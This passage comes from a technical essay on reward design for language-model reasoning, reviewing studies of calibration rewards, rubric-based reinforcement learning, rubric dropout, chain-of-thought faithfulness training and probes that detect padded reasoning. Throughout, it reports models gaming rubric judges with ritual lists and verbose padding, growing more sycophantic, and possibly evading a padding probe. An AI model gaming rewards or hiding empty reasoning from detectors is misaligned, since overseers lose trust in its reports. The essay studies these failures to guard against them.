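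The flight task was a harder test of whether the model had learned to infer preferences. Calibration error on this task fell from 0.467 to 0.218, but accuracy rose only from 37.8% to 39.3%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The model had mainly learned to be less confident in recommendations that were still little better than guesses.

The posteriors are also only as good as the programs. If a model writes a program that wrongly treats effort as constant across matches, the software will compute posteriors from that assumption and the student will learn them. Zhang and colleagues checked only some of the programs against published ones and human answers. Their method covers numerical and multiple-choice questions, and the labels contain no intermediate reasoning.

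### Good probabilities without written evaluation

All these methods train on the final answer or distribution, and a proper score does reward a model for using evidence. In the server case, the database hypothesis had a probability of 0.33 before the engineer looked at the traffic pattern, and 0.76 or 0.14 afterwards. A model that always reported 0.33 would pay an extra squared penalty of

0.30 × (0.76 − 0.33)² + 0.70 × (0.14 − 0.33)² ≈ 0.08

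per case. Training therefore favours a model whose probability responds to the clue, which is close to the working criterion for weighing. But the score is the same whether the model compares the hypotheses in writing, compares them internally or relies on some other cue that happens to predict the answer.

Damani and colleagues' experiments suggest that writing an uncertainty analysis improves calibration, but less than the reward does. When they told the RLCR model to leave out its analysis, calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the ordinary model to write one lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. All versions still wrote their reasoning before the answer, so they could still weigh alternatives there.

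In mathematics, the RLCR model's calibration improved although its analyses remained generic and often did not refer to particular steps of the solution. The researchers then fine-tuned the starting model on 500 analyses by DeepSeek-R1 that were more specific, before applying RLCR. AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.78, which suggests that better analyses help identify wrong answers. The extra training also lowered accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%, largely because the model put stray numbers in its answers.

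To test whether the analyses contain useful information, the researchers also trained classifiers to predict whether an answer was right. The classifiers were given either the ordinary model's responses or RLCR responses with the confidence removed. Small classifiers did better with the RLCR text, but a classifier with 7 billion parameters did about equally well with both. The analysis seems to spell out signs of error that a capable classifier can already find in the solution. When the RLCR model wrote several analyses of the same answer, its confidence usually changed little. Damani and colleagues treat this as desirable consistency, but it would also happen if the analysis had little influence on the confidence.

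Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, measured how much confidence changes over the whole reasoning process. They trained models to state one confidence before reasoning and another after answering. The target for the first was the share of attempts at the question that succeeded, and for the second, whether the particular answer was right. On unfamiliar datasets, the 7-billion-parameter model raised its confidence by an average of 5.0 percentage points when its answer was right and lowered it by 3.6 when it was wrong. These changes are in the right direction but small, which means the model had already formed much of its final confidence when it had seen only the question. The averages could hide larger changes in individual cases.

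Their experiments also include an extreme case of calibration without evaluation. A 30-billion-parameter model that stated its confidence only before reasoning had a calibration error of 0.023 on mathematics problems, but its AUROC was 0.508. It gave nearly the same number every time, close to its average accuracy. CALIBER had almost the same calibration error, 0.022, with an AUROC of 0.797.

A model may not act on the probabilities it reports, even when they are accurate. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B tables of data, weather descriptions and clinical notes for which they knew the true probability of an outcome. The model had to report that probability and, in a separate conversation, make a decision with stated penalties for errors. For example, if the penalty is 3 for a false hail warning and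 7 for a missed storm, the model should warn whenever the probability of hail is above 0.3.

Rewarding only the reported probabilities made them more accurate but improved the decisions much less. When only the decisions were rewarded, they improved, but the reported probabilities changed little. The model trained only on decisions may have learned a shortcut from evidence to action, or it may have had better internal estimates that it did not report. Its advantage shrank when it had to state a probability before deciding. Dividing the training examples between the two tasks improved both, whether or not the model could see its stated probability when deciding.

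## Training rewards that produce or prevent empty deliberation

A squared-error reward favors accurate probabilities, regardless of what the model writes before stating them. Developers who want a model to discuss rival hypotheses openly may prefer to reward the discussion itself, usually with a rubric, which is a list of criteria that a judge model scores one by one. For the failed server, one criterion might be "mentions at least two alternative causes". A model can meet it by adding "it could also be the database or the network" to a diagnosis it has already made, so the criterion rewards ritual listing as much as real comparison.

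### What a checklist pays for

Let w_k be the weight of criterion k, and let s_k be 1 if the judge thinks the response meets it and 0 otherwise. The usual reward is

R = Σ w_k s_k / Σ w_k

Suppose the server rubric has five criteria of equal weight: the response mentions two alternative causes, refers to the traffic pattern, recommends a fix, suggests better monitoring, and names the correct cause. A response that wrongly blames the deployment but meets the other four criteria scores 0.8. The reply "database overload, because the errors follow the traffic" is right and gives the decisive clue, but it scores only 0.4.

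Many developers then train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards:

advantage of response i = (R_i − average R) / standard deviation of R

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable. If none of the responses names the correct cause and they differ only in whether they list alternatives, training can only reinforce the list.

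In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (May 2026) measured how far rubric-based training can drift from quality. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, then had three evaluators (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) compare its responses with those of the original model. In the medical run with the more reliable training judge, the evaluators preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

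The damage may come from how the rubrics were weighted. Criteria that reward a response for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that check whether it is correct or avoids something carried 8.6%. During training, the share of "containing" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and avoidance criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. This is a correlation from one training run per setting, and nobody changed the weights to see whether the damage would disappear.

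Mahmoud and colleagues did not test lists of hypotheses, but it is fairly safe to infer that their result applies to them. "Mentions at least two alternatives" is a "containing" criterion and is very easy to meet.

A developer could make the criterion stricter by requiring that the response "mentions two alternatives and explains which evidence counts against them", but that only helps if the judge checks both parts. In 32.9% of the judging errors the study classified, the judge credited a multi-part criterion although one part was missing. In another 16.6%, the response made the main claim but left out the required reason, contrast or qualification. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, errors also became more common as the model learned to exploit them. All three reference models rejected 39% of newly credited medical criteria early in training and 65% at the end. With GPT-OSS-120B as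 the judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

### Criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) attributes much of the problem to adding up scores for separate criteria. When a judge scores each criterion separately, a model can make up for missing the one that matters by meeting several easy ones. Given only the prompt "My baby has a fever", a version of Qwen3-4B trained this way wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both criteria that doctors had written for the case.

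The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, each of which earns its weight only if every criterion in it holds:

group score = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_n

where q_i is 1 if the response meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't. Each group also has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, which cancels its score.

This changes how much a model gains by meeting an easy criterion. Suppose a group for the server case requires the model to name a rival, cite a clue that separates it from the leading hypothesis, and draw the conclusion that the clue supports. The model does these independently, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. If it starts naming a rival every time, a sum of three equally weighted criteria rises by 0.17 on average, but the group score rises by only 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.03. If the model already did each of the other two 90% of the time, the group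 score would rise by about 0.41. Naming rivals therefore raises the group score substantially only if the model usually meets the other two criteria as well.

The table shows medical results for Qwen3-4B. Coverage is the score on ordinary rubrics, and appropriateness is the score on doctors' criteria not used in training.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
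| Sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Whole checklist scored at once | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |

Grouping the same criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Partial credit and a single overall score did about as well, so strictness doesn't seem to be essential. In all these versions, no criterion is rewarded by itself.

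All the trained models in the table still scored well below the untrained one. ProRubric adds up its groups' scores, so extra material can still raise the reward, and its responses averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. In medicine, fine-tuning on example responses did better than any of these rewards, with an appropriateness score of 66.3, although at a larger model size it lowered the score on a science benchmark by 12 points. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the problem to what rubrics leave out. The results are consistent with that explanation too, since regrouping the criteria recovered only about a third of the loss.

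The researchers also ran a test that needs no training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and scored them again. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. With the grouped criteria, naming an item lowered the reward by 0.3. A developer could test a rubric about hypotheses the same way, by adding to finished answers a sentence that lists two alternative hypotheses and checking whether the reward rises.

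### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues tried a simpler remedy in *Rubric Dropout* (August 2026). At each training step, the software ignores a random share of the criteria, using the same selection for every response to a prompt so that the responses' rewards stay comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion then earns its reward only some of the time.

GPT-4o-mini was the judge for training Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked their quality on outside benchmarks. In the ordinary medical run with the largest model, the score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. Dropping about half of the criteria raised Claude's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The largest gains for any model size were 3 points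 in medicine and 7 in science. The 8-billion-parameter model also met 55.9% of the science criteria that required a comparison, up from 41.9%, but the 4-billion-parameter model showed no such gain when the same share of criteria was dropped.

The best scores during training were nearly the same with and without dropout. The main benefit of dropout was that scores declined more slowly after the peak, so a developer who stopped at the peak would gain little from it. But finding the peak requires the better judge, which costs 20 times as much per token.

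Dropout also leaves the basic incentive alone. If every criterion has the same chance f of being absent, then the expected difference between a response's total and the group average is

(1 − f) × (the difference with the full rubric)

and GRPO's scaling largely removes a constant factor. A list of alternatives therefore earns as much relative to everything else as before. What dropout adds is noise, which is greatest for responses that owe their advantage to a single criterion.

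Randomly dropping criteria has less effect when the rubric is redundant. If three criteria all require alternatives in different words, and each is dropped half the time, all three are dropped together in only one step out of eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria as a block, which removes the whole requirement in half of the steps. A perfunctory list would still earn the points in the other half. Block dropping raised Claude's scores further in both subjects and at every model size.

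### Reasoning that predicts other answers

Instead of asking what the reasoning contains, a reward can ask whether it tells the reader how the model would behave if the question changed. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, published such a method in February 2026. In its main version, it works as follows:

1. The model answers a two-option question that contains a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one option.
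2. It answers the same question without the cue.
3. A second model, the simulator, reads the reasoning and answer from step 1 and predicts the answer in step 2.
4. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning, up to ten times, until the simulator gets it right.
5. Training makes the successful reasoning more probable and the unsuccessful reasoning less probable.

The quantity to minimize is

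loss = −R × log p(successful reasoning) − 0.4 × R × log(1 − p(unsuccessful reasoning))

where each p also covers the answer that goes with the reasoning, and R depends on whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator compared with seeing the answer alone.

Hase and Potts measured the effect by combining two rates: how often the simulator detected that a cue had changed the answer, and how often it correctly classified an answer as unchanged by the cue. The combined score rose by about 35 points for gpt-oss-120b. On SNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator detected 87% of the influenced answers, up from 12% before training, with false alarms below 3%.

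A second version replaced the cues with generic changes to the question, such as asking for the least instead of the most, and raised the simulator's accuracy by only about 2 points. On two of the four main datasets, that gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, not from its reasoning. Training on cues didn't improve results on generic changes, or vice versa.

The method did poorly with cues against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, the score rose from 34% to 72% for cues that favoured an option, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. Cues against an option are the ones that matter to someone who wants to know why a model rejected it.

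A more basic limit for this purpose is that the reward depends on candour, not good judgment. In one example, a person admits to eating their husband's doughnut, asks whether that was morally unacceptable, and says they think it wasn't. After training, gpt-oss-120b argued that it was unacceptable, said it would adjust to the user's opinion, and gave the same answer as before training. In the server case, a model that always blames the deployment could write "I would say this whatever the traffic pattern". That would at least reveal that its deliberation was empty, but the model would still earn the full reward because the simulator would predict its answer correctly.

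### Reasoning whose order matters

Other training rewards favor answers that depend on the model's reasoning text. One way to measure this dependence is to delete part of the text or insert a mistake and see how the answer changes. In October 2026, Yu, Chen and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B with rewards of this kind in *CRoS* and found that the model learned to make itself easy to disrupt.

With two rewards based on deletion, the model wrote an average of only 350 and 316 tokens of reasoning, compared with 1,890 when it was rewarded for correct answers alone. Less than a third of the responses included an explicit derivation of the answer. A reward based on inserted mistakes was meant to make reasoning matter, but it discouraged self-checking, because a model that checks its work can recover from a planted mistake and so receives less reward than one that never checks. The share of responses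 containing self-correction fell from 18% to 12%. On a number puzzle, the share of steps that tried out calculations fell from 80% to 31%, so the model did much less of the exploration that could turn up competing hypotheses.

CRoS changes only the order of the lines, so the text keeps its content. Its score is

F = ℓ(original reasoning) − average ℓ(scrambled reasoning)

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token of the model's final answer, given the question and the reasoning. A frozen copy of the starting model calculates it for two scrambled versions. Suppose a one-word answer has a probability of 0.9 after the original reasoning, and of 0.6 and 0.45 after the scrambled versions. With natural logarithms, F is −0.11 − (−0.65), or about 0.55. The software then ranks the correct responses to each question by F and gives those with higher scores a larger bonus. Wrong answers get no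 bonus.

After training on two kinds of puzzle, the model got 46.8% of problems right on five unfamiliar datasets, compared with 41.8% when trained on correctness alone and 43.8% with the best of the other rewards. When a planted hint changed its answer, it acknowledged the hint in 34.0% of cases, compared with 20.2% for the untrained model and 18.8% for the model trained on correctness alone. About 74% of its steps on the number puzzle were still trial calculations.

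But the model also became more likely to go along with hints. Its sycophancy score was 0.218, compared with 0.106 before training and 0.139 after training on correctness alone. It declined to answer only 4.0% of impossible questions, down from 11.3%. Yu and colleagues suggest that when a model relies more on its own text, it is more likely to carry a bad intermediate answer through to the end.

Scrambling may also favour chains of deduction over comparisons of hypotheses. A chain of deductions stops making sense when its steps are reordered, but a comparison that considers three causes in turn may read almost as well in another order. It would then get a low score even though each cause affected the conclusion. The puzzle results don't show whether CRoS discourages such comparisons.

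### Withholding reward for text after commitment

ProFIL, which Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, introduced in May 2026, targets text that comes after the commitment point. They forced answers at each step of a model's reasoning and marked everything after the first correct one as padding. They then trained a probe to recognize padding from the activations of a frozen copy of the starting model. During reinforcement learning, this copy reads each response, and the probe gives it an average padding score p̄. The reward is

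reward = r if p̄ < τ, and 0 otherwise

where r is the ordinary reward for a correct answer and τ is a threshold, 0.2 for coding and 0.5 elsewhere. A correct response with too much padding therefore earns nothing.

They compared this with ordinary training, using two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. For tool use, the padding column shows the average share of planning blocks that the probe flagged, and in the other rows it shows the share of responses.

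| Task | Flagged as padding | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.6% → 0% | 77.8% → 83.0% |
| Coding | 26.7% → 7.6% | 21.4% → 18.3% |
| Tool use | 52.7% → 46.8% | 52.9% → 55.9% |
| General knowledge | 1.6% → 0.8% | 62.4% → 62.4% |

Parekh and Goyal summarize this as a reduction of 11% to 100%, but the 100% is a fall from three flagged responses to none out of 500. Only coding showed a large change. The final model solved 24 of 131 coding problems and the ordinary model solved 28, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper's headline gain in coding accuracy, from 30% to 37%, compares the best scores reached during training. Each condition had a single training run.

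A length penalty produced shorter coding responses than ProFIL, but the share flagged as padding rose to 37.4%.

The definition of padding can include useful comparisons of competing hypotheses. A model forced to answer a four-option question at the start will be right a quarter of the time by luck, and everything it writes afterwards then counts as padding, even a careful comparison of the options. The filter could also remove alternatives considered later, which Yoon and colleagues' experiment suggested can make a model's confidence more accurate.

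### When the detector becomes the target

A detector of empty deliberation that works well on ordinary responses may stop working once it is used to set the reward. Training then favours whatever lowers the detector's score. The model can give up empty deliberation or continue it in a form the detector misses, and the score falls in both cases.

ProFIL's design blocks one route. Since the probe reads the activations of a frozen copy, the trained model can't lower its score by rearranging its own activations, but it could still find wording that the probe fails to recognize. Parekh and Goyal therefore ran several checks:

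- GPT-4.1 rated 100 coding responses from each model without seeing the probe's scores. It judged 49% to be free of padding after ordinary training and 73% after ProFIL.
- A judge compared pairs of responses and chose the more padded one relative to its length. It chose the ordinary model's response in 71% of mathematics pairs and 72% of tool-use pairs, but in only 57% of coding pairs and 58% of general-knowledge pairs.
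- They labelled coding responses afresh by forcing answers, and the original probe still separated padded from unpadded ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.
- A new probe, trained on the final model's own activations, found nearly the same fall in padding on the coding task, from 29.0% to 6.9%.

The fresh labels are the most direct evidence because they come from the model's behaviour rather than another reader's impression. The probe had reached 0.928 on held-out coding data before training, so the perfect score is a little surprising, and the later test may have been easier. The 57% for coding is weak support, and coding had the largest measured improvement. Together, the checks make it unlikely that the model only learned to change the probe's score without reducing padding, but they can't show that the probe's criterion for padding was right.

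### Depending on a one-sided argument

Suppose a model reasons that the deployment went out at six, the server errors began at five past six, and new code often causes errors, so the deployment is to blame. Its answer might change if someone deleted or altered any of these steps. The reasoning would then pass a test of whether the answer depends on it, even though it considers no rival explanation.

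These rewards depend on changes to the reasoning text, whereas the working criterion for weighing concerns changes to the evidence about a rival.

Depending on its reasoning steps may even make a model easier to mislead. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models and counted how often the answer changed. Among the eleven models with enough data, those that depended more on their steps tended to be more sycophantic (a correlation of 0.53). With so few models, this could be chance (p = 0.09), but it is consistent with the CRoS result.

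Another trial, which used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 200 mathematics problems, rewarded the model when removing a reasoning step changed its answer. The average reward was higher than with training on correctness (−0.14 against −0.34), but that doesn't show whether the model compared anything.

Another of their experiments is more useful for designing training cases. They wrote short reviews with either one clue to the reviewer's opinion or conflicting clues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. For Claude Opus, removing a sentence of reasoning changed the answer in 3% of tests with a single clue and 35% with conflicting clues. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figures were 8% and 28%, and for GPT-OSS-120B, 18% and 30%. A model has little need to use its reasoning in cases where all the evidence points one way.

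### A reward for using rivals

A reward aimed at rivals could use pairs of cases that offer the same hypotheses but have different correct answers. The server case and its reversed version, in which the errors arrive steadily, are such a pair. Let c₁ and c₂ be 1 if the model gets the corresponding version right and 0 if it doesn't. The reward for the pair is

R = c₁ × c₂

A model scores 1 if it follows the clue and 0 if it always blames the deployment. On ordinary incident reports, where deployments might cause 95% of failures, always blaming the deployment would score 0.95 on average, leaving few errors for training to correct.

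The pairs need some further safeguards, most of which follow from the tests of rejected alternatives described earlier:

- A third version should add an irrelevant sentence about the losing hypothesis, and the answer should stay the same.
- Some versions should contain weak evidence that lowers the probability of the leading hypothesis without overturning it. There, a squared-error reward on the stated probabilities would work better than a reward for the answer.
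- Each case should say how common the causes are. A model trained on equal numbers of database and deployment failures might otherwise learn that they are equally common everywhere, and neglect priors much as the ACH matrix does.
- The evidence should conflict, and the deciding clue should vary in kind and position, so that the model can't learn to read only one sentence.

This reward would not guarantee an honest written comparison, because a model could follow the evidence internally and still attach a ritual list of hypotheses. To make the text informative, a developer could add a simulator that reads the model's reasoning on one version in the pair and predicts the model's answer to the other. Used alone, the simulator would also reward a model that admits it never changes its mind, which the reward for the pair would not do.

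All-or-nothing rewards can leave a model with nothing to learn from. If it gets each of three versions right 30% of the time, independently, it gets all three right in 2.7% of attempts. In a group of eight attempts, there is an 80% chance that all of them fail, in which case every advantage is zero. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reported a similar problem when it merged all its criteria into one group. In about two thirds of the sampled groups, every attempt received the same reward. Partial credit early in training might help.

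Several methods come close to this design. *DeFacto* (2025) trains Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images, on pictures with and without the key evidence. When the evidence is missing, it rewards the answer "Unknown" and penalizes any guess, most heavily if the guess is the answer that was correct for the original picture. This targets the behavior of the biology agents, which kept naming PECAM1 after its data was gone. But removing evidence doesn't make a different answer correct, so the model learns when to abstain but not when to switch answers.

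*Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026) describes a failed early attempt that used edited patient data. It rewarded the model for any change of answer, whether the model had corrected a mistake or abandoned a right answer, and the two effects cancelled out. A reward for switching must depend on which answer the new evidence supports.

*Evidence-RL* (2026) ranks correct answers about images by how well the relevant part of the image supports them:

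R = c × ½ × (1 + tanh(m / 0.2)) + 0.1 × m

Here c is the score for correctness and m measures the support for the answer. A correct answer earns about 0.90 if m is 0.2 and 0.50 if m is 0. The reward favours well-supported answers, but it doesn't require a second case in which the evidence supports a different answer.

*Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) derives its reward from tests that compare the evidence for different answers. On a dataset about sentiment in video, 65% to 85% of the variation in its reward separated right predictions from wrong ones, compared with 30% to 36% for two rubric methods. But the comparison happens in the scoring, so a model could learn which answers score well without comparing the evidence itself.

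Hase and Potts's generic changes produce pairs of questions with different correct answers, but their method rewards predictability. None of these methods rewards a model for following the evidence to different hypotheses in matched cases, so no results yet show whether such a reward would produce real comparison or a new way of passing the test.
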